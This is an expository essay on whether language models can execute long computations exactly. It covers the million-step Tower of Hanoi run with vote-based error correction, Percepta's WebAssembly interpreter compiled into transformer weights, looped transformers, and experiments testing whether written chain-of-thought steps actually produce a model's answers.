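Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made a separate call for each move. The prompt contained the previous move, the current arrangement and this rule:

- If the previous move did not move disc 1, move disc 1 one peg clockwise.
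- If it did, make the only legal move that does not involve disc 1.

In each call, the model replied with the next move and the new arrangement of discs. No call contained the history of the run, so old errors could not influence new steps and the text never got longer. In preliminary tests, the error rate stayed about the same regardless of the number of discs. Pushkin and Abbé likewise found that isolating each step improved reliability more than only shortening the context.

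Isolation alone would not have been enough. With short replies, the model made roughly one error in a thousand steps, so its chance of completing the run would have been practically zero. An outside program therefore asked for at least three replies to every step and continued until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong replies agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*), where *k* is the required lead. For an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, this gives:

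| Required lead | Wrong decisions | Chance of completing all the moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote by which the winning answer must lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on complete runs is far less effective. Sinha and colleagues tried taking the most common final total from several attempts, and this helped only marginally.

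The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to err on every step, which was not quite true. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The third peg held a stack with disc 14 at the bottom and disc 2 on top, and in the wrong replies the model treated disc 14 as the top one, apparently because it read the list from the wrong end. The right answer still won, but voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes more than half the time.

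The work was divided as follows:

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Supplying the rule | The researchers, in every prompt |
| Choosing each move and writing the new arrangement | The model |
| Storing the arrangement and building the next prompt | The outside program |
| Rejecting suspicious replies and counting votes | The outside program |
| Stopping after the right number of moves | The outside program |

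The program rejected replies that were misformatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were more often wrong. It also rejected any arrangement that did not contain each of the 20 discs exactly once. This check uses knowledge of the puzzle, although Meyerson and colleagues treat it as part of the format check. It catches the kind of copying error that made models fail at Checker Jumping. The program did not check whether a move was legal or followed the rule.

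The model therefore performed every step of the procedure, and the program could not have solved the puzzle without it. But the model handled only one step at a time, so it did not sustain a million-step run by itself. The run also used at least 800 million tokens, since each move took three replies and the shortest replies were about 256 tokens long.

### Comparison with hardware

Needing outside error correction to complete a run is no reason to deny that a model is a processor, because ordinary computers rely on error correction too. Meyerson and colleagues point out that bits in computers get lost or flipped all the time, and that error correction lets people treat the machines as deterministic.

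The error rates are very different, however. At the rate implied by GPT-5's result in Sinha's test, a chip that executes a billion instructions per second would make about 100,000 errors every second. Hardware error correction also works on bits, whatever program is running, while the voting scheme needs somebody to divide the task into small steps with exact answers. Voting works only if the model's most common answer is right at every step. Meyerson and colleagues began to automate the work of dividing tasks by having models split up multiplication problems themselves. With enough votes, this version got every product of two five-digit numbers in the test right and reached 95% accuracy for six-digit numbers.

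Generating text token by token corrects some errors automatically. Raju and Netrapalli note that a network's final vector can be slightly off and still be closest to the right token. Picking that token removes the small error, much as a digital circuit treats any voltage near the upper level as a 1. If the model passed vectors from step to step instead, small errors could accumulate. But if an error is large enough to produce a wrong token, the next step takes that wrong token as input.

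### Recent results on long arithmetic

*AI-rithmetic* (February 2026) tested models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits, with the instruction to "write just the answer". The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. The only exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The instruction discourages models from writing out the steps, so the results probably understate what they can do with a full scratchpad.

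Newer models do better at multiplication, which takes more work. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by the school method requires 81 single-digit products as well as the carries. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of 67 models, each model attempts seven multiplications five times each. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The models may have seen that product in training, because it is a well-known curiosity. Five correct answers out of five on a single multiplication are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

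Models can also track exact values over long runs with help from tools. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes running MD5, a standard algorithm for computing a file's checksum, through a 196-step sequence of tool calls in which later calls depend on earlier results. This is not token-only execution, but a single wrong digit carried from one call to the next would make the checksum wrong.

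*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure than a 50% or 80% success rate. A model's zero-error horizon is the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. This standard is closer to what people expect of a chip. For multiplication, a system that passes every problem to a calculator may have an infinite horizon, but a model that has a calculator may still do small multiplications itself and get some wrong.

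## An interpreter built into a transformer's weights

Engineers can calculate weights that always produce the correct next token, as theorists do in the universality proofs, instead of training a network until it gets almost every step right. In March 2026, Christos Tzamos and others at the AI company Percepta did this for an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Percepta's blog, *Field Notes*, describes the result as a computer inside a transformer that executes arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

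The network is tiny, with 7 layers and vectors of 36 numbers. The code Tzamos printed in the post gives it about 64,000 weights, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors and back. These weights implement WebAssembly, a set of simple low-level instructions that compilers can translate C into. The prompt contains the compiled program, and the network runs it by writing an execution trace, using at most five tokens per instruction. To run a different program, the user changes only the prompt, as with Qiu and colleagues' programmable transformer.

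### Running 3 + 5

WebAssembly keeps the numbers it is working on in a stack, and most instructions take their inputs from the top and put their result back there. The prompt for adding 3 and 5 contains four instructions, which put 3 on the stack, put 5 on top of it, add the two numbers and output the result. Four bytes follow each instruction. After the first two instructions, these bytes hold the number, least significant byte first, so 3 becomes 03 00 00 00. After the other two, they are all zero.

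The network then writes a trace. Each of the trace's first three lines has four byte tokens and a fifth token that gives the change in the stack's depth, along with two flags that the next table leaves out.

| Instruction | Bytes written | Change in depth | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3 | 03 00 00 00 | +1 | 3 |
| Constant 5 | 05 00 00 00 | +1 | 3, 5 |
| Add | 08 00 00 00 | −1 | 8 |

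It finishes by writing out(08) and halt.

A transformer can only append to its trace, so it can't overwrite a stack in memory as an ordinary interpreter would. It uses running sums and lookups to recover the current stack from the trace, which never contains the stack as a whole.

Before the addition, the network needs the depth of the stack. It computes this by summing the changes so far, +1 + 1 = 2, just as the earlier Turing machine simulation summed the moves along the tape. Another running sum gives the current position in the program.

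The two numbers to add are therefore in slots 2 and 1. The model computed the second slot number from the running sum when it processed the token 05, which doesn't contain the number itself, and later layers can use it as an address. Other heads look up the latest values in the two slots, the feed-forward network adds them, and the model writes the result to slot 1. That slot now has two entries in the trace, 3 and 8, and the output instruction must read the 8.

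### Looking up an address with two numbers

Attention scores each key by its dot product with the query, so the lookup needs keys that give the highest score to the right address. Keys of one number each would not work, because the highest score would always go to the largest or the smallest key. Two numbers are enough. A value stored at address *j* gets the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and a lookup of address *i* uses the query (*i*, 1). The score is then

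> 2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

The Turing machine simulation finds the square under the head with the same formula, which is highest when *j* = *i*.

In a circulated copy of the post, the second number in the key is *j*², without the minus sign. The score would then be (*i* + *j*)² − *i*², and every lookup would return the value at the highest address. These are the scores for a lookup of address 3:

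| Address *j* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the minus sign | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Without it | 0 | 7 | 16 | 27 | 40 | 55 |

Several values at the same address would get equal scores. Tzamos writes that a head should return the most recent value, but also that it averages ties, which would make 3 + 5 output 5.5. The Turing machine simulation's small bonus for later entries solves this and can go into the key's second number.

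The squares also require precise arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, or 4,096 squared, so keys for addresses above 4,096 can be inexact. With 64 bits, the limit rises to an address of about 95 million. The network is therefore exact only within a range that depends on its number format, much as an ordinary processor is.

### Faster lookups

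Ordinary attention compares each query with every earlier key. Over a million tokens, this is about 500 billion comparisons per head. Percepta avoids most of them by storing the keys as points in a plane. The point with the highest score in any direction lies on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make around all the points. A standard data structure can find that point in logarithmic time.

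With the keys above, the score rises as *j* increases until *j* reaches *i*, then falls. The software can therefore compare the scores of two neighbouring keys in the middle, see whether the score is rising or falling, and discard the half of the keys that can't contain the peak. A million keys take about 20 such comparisons, so a million lookups take about 20 million. Percepta calls this "exponentially faster", which is true of a single lookup, but the work for a whole run of *t* tokens falls only from about *t*² to about *t* log *t*.

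An independent rebuild found a real but smaller saving. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) reports a 35-fold speed-up with 50,000 entries, although the number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 3,000. Computers scan long lists very efficiently, which may explain the difference. The post also argues that the emphasis on the convex hull is slightly misleading. The hull itself rules out none of the points (2*j*, −*j*²), because they all lie on it. The gain comes from the way the score rises and falls.

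The method assumes hard attention, which returns only the top-scoring value. Tzamos calls the model "a completely standard PyTorch transformer", but PyTorch's standard attention uses softmax. The difference matters little for lookups of distinct addresses, because multiplying the queries by 50 would reduce a neighbouring address's relative weight to less than 10⁻¹⁵. However, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, another independent version, requires a custom forward pass with separate modes for hard attention and summing.

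### The Sudoku demonstration

For a longer test, Percepta ran a conventional Sudoku solver on the network. Tzamos reports that the network had 100% accuracy on hard Sudokus and solved a famously difficult one designed by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. The network generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, so it can generate about five million in three minutes.

The demonstration shows that a transformer can solve Sudoku even though it cannot take back a token, a limit often used to explain why language models fail at the puzzle. The tokens record a search, so the solver can write down a guess, find a contradiction and write down a different guess. An early wrong guess does no harm as long as the record of the search is correct.

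The accuracy follows from the construction, because a correct solver will produce a correct solution if the network implements each instruction correctly. The Lag-system proof offered a similar guarantee for Llama 4, but only when other software gave the model two symbols at a time. Percepta's network works from its complete trace in a single run, without a context manager to select its input, which is token-only execution in the strict sense. The decoding software performs the fast search through the keys, but this only speeds up the attention that the network's weights specify.

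### Looped transformers

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues had already set a transformer's weights by hand so that it would run programs. The input contains both the instructions and the data, like a punch card. A fixed number of layers executes an instruction and updates the memory, and the output becomes the next input. A machine can be universal with a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less.

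| | Giannou and colleagues | Percepta |
|---|---|---|
| What each pass adds to the next input | An updated memory, as vectors | One token |
| Old values | The network overwrites them | They stay in the trace |
| Size of the memory | Fixed by the input | Grows with the trace |
| Instructions | A simple set made for the purpose | WebAssembly |

A looped transformer avoids the growing trace, so its steps don't get slower as the run goes on. But it passes vectors from step to step instead of written tokens, so it does not show what a model can execute through its output. Its capacity is also limited. Turkcan's *Loom* describes a later looped design with eight layers that runs C programs using 22 kinds of instruction. Its largest version has 9 million parameters and holds programs of up to 1,792 instructions.

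### Compiled and learned weights

The main objection to Percepta's result is that nobody trained the network on text. Percepta's post is unclear about whether the network was trained. It says that Percepta built the interpreter into the weights, but also that the model "learns an interpreter", and Maxim AI's *Computation Beyond Tool Use* describes the network as trained. The original post showed the network's layout in code, but not its weights or the software that calculates them. By 25 March Percepta had put transformer-vm on GitHub, described as "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". *mlx-transformer-vm*, an unfinished third-party version, lists the original's components, including one that constructs the weights analytically.

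Percepta's follow-up, "Constructing an LLM-Computer", explains how to represent traditional programs as weights, according to PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*. The prompt then no longer has to contain the program. But building the program in makes the network less general, since a network with a built-in Sudoku solver is closer to a chip designed for one job than to a general-purpose processor.

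The rebuild described on austegard.com used only Percepta's post as its source. An AI agent wrote it in a day and a half, directed by a software architect with no machine learning background. Its network used 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters, and its traces matched those of an ordinary interpreter token for token on every test program. oaustegard later extended it to 55 instructions in *llm-as-computer* and ran it for more than a million steps. These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they do not test Percepta's own network.

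The agent also tried training a network to execute programs, with much less success. The network learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but not to add them reliably. It got at most 39 of 50 traces entirely right. The problem disappeared when the agent went back to compiled weights. The post concludes that gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps, was the bottleneck.

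That conclusion is too general to draw from a small experiment on a machine with no graphics processor. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Giannou's co-authors, later used gradient descent to train a looped transformer that runs SUBLEQ programs. *Can You Train a Computer?* reports more than 99.5% accuracy on programs that were not in the training data, including division and square roots. The model's memory is small, and Papailiopoulos presents it as a proof of possibility, not a practical processor. Training can therefore find an interpreter, not just a single procedure like Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku search, but the trained interpreter makes mistakes that a compiled one would not.

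Compiled weights are useful for answering questions about the architecture. When a trained model fails, the cause may be its training or the transformer itself. *ALTA* introduces a programming language and compiler for separating these explanations, because a compiled program that works shows that the architecture can represent the solution. By the same reasoning, Percepta's result shows that a transformer can execute long programs exactly by writing tokens, within the limits of its arithmetic and memory.

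We can learn very little from Percepta's network about ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights come from training on text. Tzamos argues that connecting a model to tools does not give the model itself the ability to compute, just as building airplanes did not give humans the ability to fly. The same analogy applies to Percepta's network, since building a different transformer that could execute programs did not make existing language models any better at executing them.

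### An ordinary processor is faster

At five tokens per instruction, 30,000 tokens per second is 6,000 instructions per second, while a laptop's chip executes billions. The network has to run on such a chip, which performs about 64,000 multiplications per token if it uses every weight. Adding 3 and 5 therefore takes around 320,000 multiplications.

Tzamos replies that calling a tool is opaque, whereas every step of the network's run appears in the trace. This is a weak argument for the network, because an ordinary interpreter can also log its steps for a language model to read. The post also says that a system unable to compute "cannot truly internalize what computation is", but Percepta has not shown that a model reasons better with an interpreter in its weights.

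austegard.com finds a better reason. Developers could train a larger model through the computation, so that it learns from the effects of its choices on a program's result, which an ordinary WebAssembly interpreter does not allow. Percepta has not demonstrated this either, and hard attention makes it difficult. Gradient descent relies on knowing how a tiny change in a number would affect the result. If a query for address 3 becomes 3.01, the lookup returns exactly the same value, so the model gets no indication of which way to move. If it goes from 3.49 to 3.51, the lookup suddenly returns the value at address 4.

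In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) addresses this problem with a different kind of exact lookup. Each key is a row of 64 values that are either 1 or −1, and a query retrieves the latest key that matches it exactly. Training starts with a smooth form of attention and gradually makes it stricter. Brösamle trained language models with up to 834 million parameters this way. The larger ones predicted text about as well as ordinary transformers slightly more than half their size, and were clearly worse than ordinary transformers at retrieving information from far back in a text. Models can therefore learn language with exact lookups, but so far they perform considerably worse than ordinary transformers of the same size. Tzamos leaves open how well large models would learn with Percepta's two-dimensional keys.

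### Adding a processor to a language model

Percepta's network reads and writes only programs and traces, so it is not a language model in the usual sense. *A CPU Inside an LLM* classes it as a dedicated machine for the same reason. Tzamos suggests pairing such a network with a slower general model. Other developers have since put processors into the weights of existing language models.

One of these is Qwenputer, which adds layers containing a compiled 32-bit processor to Qwen3.5-4B. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes a successor, QwenPU, that can run another language model as a C program. The inner model has only 260,000 parameters, but QwenPU has to generate about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story that the inner model writes.

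To use fewer tokens, Chawla and Dhiman compiled a small story generator directly into the added layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The generator needs one token per character, compared with about 25,000 for QwenPU, but it predicts text less well than the model QwenPU runs. The network can also no longer load a different program, and the original language model is barely used. Routing software prompts it with the question of whether the user wants a story and compares its scores for "yes" and "no". While the generator is writing, the software can skip the original layers without changing the output. The work is therefore divided as it is in a tool call, although the language model and the generator are in one set of weights.

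The arithmetic circuits in *A CPU Inside an LLM* work more closely with the language model. They detect sums in ordinary text and return control to the model after the answer. In the 1,200-problem test, Qwen 3.5 4B got 47% right without the circuits and nearly all with them, and its scores on reasoning tests hardly changed. The circuits never switched on by mistake in more than 10,000 texts outside their intended use. But each circuit has a fixed size and finishes within a single pass, so it cannot run a program with a loop of unknown length. That would require a written trace like Percepta's.

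Language models can also write such weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave leading models a game's description and source code and asked for the weights of a small network that would play it. The models' notes indicate that they devised a rule-based strategy, decided what each unit should compute, and then chose weights that made the units act as on/off switches. Every model did better at the game when it wrote an ordinary program instead.

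## Whether the written steps carry out the computation

Percepta's network has to use its trace, because it keeps the state of the program nowhere else. An ordinary language model may not use the steps it writes. Suppose a model writes out 147 + 255 column by column and ends with 402. The model may have used the written carries to get that answer. It may also have worked out 402 before it wrote anything, and written out the columns only because sums in its training data look like that. Or it may have needed the extra forward passes without using the digits it wrote.

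Researchers try to tell these cases apart by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. If they edit the first line to "write 2, carry 0", a model that uses the written carry should arrive at 392, while a model that already has the answer should still write 402.

| Change | If the written steps produce the answer | If the model already has the answer | If the model only needs more passes |
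|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the steps short | The answer often changes | The answer stays the same | Accuracy falls |
| Insert an error | The answer changes to match the error | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| Replace the steps with meaningless filler | Accuracy falls to the level of a direct answer | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy stays the same |

Researchers also reword the steps without changing their content, in case the model has stored information in its choice of words.

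### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran all these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains of thought averaged only four sentences. The researchers cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. To insert an error, they had a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then had the first model continue from there.

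In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer of 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

The last two columns of the next table show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where the researchers made the cut or added the error.

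| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Effect of cutting | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the science questions, the model usually had the answer before it wrote any steps. The algebra answers depended much more on the steps. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer even though they hardly raised accuracy.

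Larger models depended less on their steps. On seven of the eight sets, writing the steps changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 175 billion. Larger models also depended less on the steps when adding 2 to 16 numbers, and models of any given size depended less on them for easier sums. Rewording the steps made almost no difference to accuracy, so the phrasing probably did not carry hidden information.

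Reasoning models, by contrast, often recover from changes to their written steps. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of thought of nine open models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. The seven kinds of edit included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own edited chain eight times. In most cases the models reached the right answer at least five times out of eight. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well.

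After an inserted error, these models typically wrote "Wait", rejected the false statement and redid the calculation, so they were not ignoring their steps. QwQ-32B's chains became 16% longer after a wrong step and 167% longer after the Wikipedia text. An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the model corrected the error, although in the table at the start of this section it suggests that the model is ignoring its steps. Correcting the error was fairly easy here, since the text before the edit was still available and every model had already solved every problem once.

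Repairing errors is useful, but it differs from strict execution because an ordinary interpreter uses the value in memory even if it is wrong. The reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test also seemed to recalculate instead of relying on their earlier answers.

Rewording reduced the reasoning models' accuracy more consistently than any other edit, although the content stayed the same. About 15% of sentences in normal chains expressed doubt. The rewording removed many of these, and the models continued in the same confident style, with doubt in under 8% of sentences. Most models also wrote much shorter chains. Conversely, when von Recum and colleagues replaced an early step in a logic problem with the start of an unrelated chain of thought, adding the word "Wait" raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points. The result of an execution should depend on the recorded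 state and not on the tone of the record, but these chains also influence how carefully the model checks its work.

### Filler tokens

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the steps with rows of "...", up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets and fell slightly on some, so for that model, the benefit of the steps came from their content.

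A year later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found tasks on which filler does help, at least after special training. In the main task, the model receives a list of multi-digit items and has to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The researchers trained transformers with four layers and 34 million parameters. With 12 items, a model with a row of dots before the answer scored 100%, while one that had to answer at once scored 66%, close to guessing, despite training five times as long.

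Twelve items make 66 pairs, and the network can process a different pair at each dot. One layer adds up the pair, the next looks for a third item that completes it, and the position that gives the answer checks whether there was a match at any dot. The network can process all the dots at the same time because no pair's sum depends on another's.

Filler does not help in the same way when each step needs the result of the one before. When a model writes "carry 1", it turns a result from its last layer into a token that the next pass receives in its first layer. A dot is the same token whatever the network computed, so it carries no result forward. Later positions can use attention to read what the network computed at earlier dots, but only from a lower layer than their own, so each dependent step uses up a layer. In a four-layer network, a thousand dots allow a thousand parallel calculations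 but only about four sequential rounds. Filler therefore leaves a transformer within TC0, the complexity class that limits a single pass, unless the number of dots grows faster than any fixed power of the input length.

Even the parallel method was hard to learn. The models that succeeded were trained on a mixture of examples with dots and examples with the pair sums written out. With dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. In eight of nine runs, models trained on ordinary step-by-step solutions, in which later steps depended on earlier ones, did not learn to use the dots.

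Pfau and colleagues thought that then-current language models were unlikely to benefit from filler. More recent models do, without any special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition math problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt contained filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites another of Greenblatt's results, in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions requiring three successive look-ups from 18% to 34%. This is consistent with the limit on serial steps, since a large model has more than enough layers for three look-ups. The extra positions may give the model more chances to find each fact.

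Extra computation probably doesn't fully explain why filler helps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences and lists of animals. The largest gains were 13 percentage points, but gains depended on the model, the task and the kind of filler. When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers, adding worked examples to the prompt made the most harmful kinds of filler the most helpful. Lists of words reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy almost to zero because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers.

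In another test, the researchers prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. Qwen3-235B still multiplied better with filler than without. The network cannot have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the network distributed attention.

### What models solve with no written steps

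Greenblatt's 45% is striking even without the filler, because most people would need paper for these problems. If a model can solve a problem immediately, a correct chain of thought for the same problem is weak evidence that the steps produced the answer.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates this ability in a newer model using a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which a model succeeds half the time. The post roughly estimates Astra's horizon without written steps at 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is uncertain because Astra gets nearly all of the test questions right. We also can't convert minutes into serial steps, because half an hour of a person's work may consist largely of recalling facts or of calculations that a network can do in parallel.

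For many questions, written steps add little. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined the results of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. The steps helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, accuracy was almost the same without them, unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. This fits the idea that written steps help most when there is a procedure to carry out.

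### Right answers from invalid traces

The steps of an ordinary chain of thought are hard to check because prose is ambiguous. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on mazes. Each training example contained a 30 × 30 maze, a trace of the standard search algorithm A\*, and the path from start to goal. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The trace records each cell A\* adds to the list or finishes with, so a program can check every line.

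The researchers then made a second training set by giving each maze the trace of a different maze. The paths were still correct.

| Training examples | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | No trace |
| Correct trace and path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Another maze's trace and correct path | 83.3% | 0% |

The model with irrelevant traces did slightly better than the one with correct traces, and both did far better than the one with no traces. After reinforcement learning, the model with irrelevant traces solved 99.5% of the mazes, compared with 89.6% for the model with correct traces. In models trained on a different type of maze, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the share of mazes solved from 56% to 89%, but the share of those solutions with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

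These results show that a trace can improve a model's answers without executing the algorithm it resembles. It is less clear how the irrelevant traces help. They might serve as filler, but mixtures of correct and irrelevant traces could do worse than either kind alone, which suggests that a consistent format also matters. The experiment varied the training data, not the traces a trained model wrote, so it does not show that the model trained on correct traces ignored them.

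However, that model executed A\* poorly on longer problems. In a version of the experiment with training traces of up to 3,500 tokens, it solved only 16% of mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. About half of those solutions came with an invalid trace.

Written steps can make answers worse. For *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated 23 million statements in propositional logic, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They fine-tuned some models to write a proof before answering "true" or "false", and others to answer directly. They then tested the models on statements that needed longer proofs than the training statements did.

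Models that wrote proofs before answering did better than models that answered directly on varied statements with fairly short proofs. They did worse on narrow families of statements, by as much as 50 percentage points on a set based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole). On the longest problems, they often kept writing and never reached an answer. Some of their correct answers followed invalid proofs.

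These tasks may have shortcuts, so a long proof does not show that the question needs many serial steps. In one of the narrow families, a statement such as "if p, then q or r or p" is true if the first part appears among the alternatives. Attention could find it in one look-up, whereas a proof has to work through the alternatives. Pigeonhole proofs can be exponentially long, but there are fast ways to check whether every pigeon can have its own hole.

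The Kempner Institute's summary of *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) attributes the losses to long traces diluting the information the model needs. That explanation comes from a much simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer determined whether one symbol led to another along a chain. Doubling the network's width doubled the longest chain it could learn to handle when it answered directly, but increased it by only about 40% when it listed the symbols first. Tong and colleagues are more cautious about the logic problems, where failure to stop was a major cause of error. All their models learned from fixed proofs, so the results may not apply to models that develop their own chains of thought through reinforcement learning.

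### Trading tokens for hidden loops

In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) reduce the number of tokens and the context window needed to simulate a Turing machine by a factor of *L*. They build on Li and Wang's construction, which uses a machine with many queues to simulate the Turing machine and writes one token for every queue step. Zhou and Lu's looped transformer runs the same block of layers *L* times before writing each token, and each run performs one queue step. With ten loops, a million queue steps take 100,000 tokens.

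The amount of computation stays about the same, since the network still runs the block a million times. The nine steps between one token and the next remain in the cache, which holds the keys and values for earlier tokens. The seventh run of the block can read only what the seventh run stored at earlier positions. Zhou and Lu therefore choose queue lengths that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *L*, so that every symbol is in the right part of the cache when the network has to read it.

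The saving is limited because *L* can be at most about *s*^(1/*k*), where *s* is the number of tape squares the Turing machine uses and *k* is the number of levels of queues in the simulation. For 1,000 squares and three levels, that is about ten loops. At this limit, the model writes a roughly constant number of tokens for each Turing machine step. The proof also assumes that the input is already in the right places in the cache. Zhou and Lu do not count the work of putting it there or show that reading an ordinary prompt would do so, and they report no experiments.

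A hidden step can hold much more information than a written one. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares a token, which carries about 15 bits, with a hidden vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers, which can hold 40,960 bits. These are capacities, and a network may use only a small part of the vector's.

With looping, the length of a trace no longer shows how many steps the model performed. The visible tokens are also harder to check. In the ten-loop example, a reader couldn't verify a token from the earlier visible ones alone, because the nine hidden steps may have used symbols the model never wrote. Someone with the program and input could still rerun the whole computation and compare every tenth state.

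### When a trace is evidence of execution

A trace is good evidence that the written steps carry out the computation if the model cannot get the answer without them. Researchers can test this by asking for the answer directly, and then again with filler in place of the steps. If both scores are close to chance and the score with the steps is high, the content of the steps must matter. Li and colleagues' small transformers met most of this standard when they tracked the order of five cups, since they failed when they had to answer at once. A current model can do far more in one pass, so it may need a much longer list of rearrangements before the task requires serial steps. Even a long trace is not good evidence if the task doesn't require them.

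Editing the trace should also change the result as the procedure predicts. In the addition example, the altered carry should produce 392, not any other wrong number. This is hard to test in models that check their work, because they can recalculate the altered value from earlier text. The test is cleaner if the model receives only the current state, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, where a model given an altered arrangement of discs would have had no history from which to restore the original.

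Changing the rules can provide similar evidence. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' test with swapped symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on short programs nearly always followed the new rules, which suggests that the model used them. But most of its full execution traces were incorrect.

For this reason, readers must also be able to check each step. A fixed format makes this possible, as it did for the mazes, but a paragraph of prose may skip a step, and then nobody can tell whether the model performed it. An invalid line shows that the written procedure went wrong, even if the answer is right. A fully valid trace shows that the model wrote the correct states, but showing that the answer depended on them requires editing the steps or comparing the results with and without them.

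## What "computer" and "general-purpose processor" can mean

Even if a model writes every line of a trace correctly and its answer depends on those lines, people can disagree about whether it has computed anything, because they mean different things by "compute". Philosophers have long tried to say what a calculator does that a stone doesn't, and their answers imply different conclusions about language models. Engineers use "processor" more narrowly, for a device with fairly specific properties.

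### Rocks, walls and programs

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam gave one of the earliest accounts of when a physical system performs a computation. On his account, it does so if we can match its states to the steps of the computation and it goes through those states in the right order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the simple mapping account.

Almost everything passes this test. The Turing machine described earlier adds one to eleven by going through the strings 1011, 1010, 1000 and 1100. A rock warming in the sun goes through four temperatures, and if we match each temperature to one of those strings, then by this test the rock has also added one to eleven.

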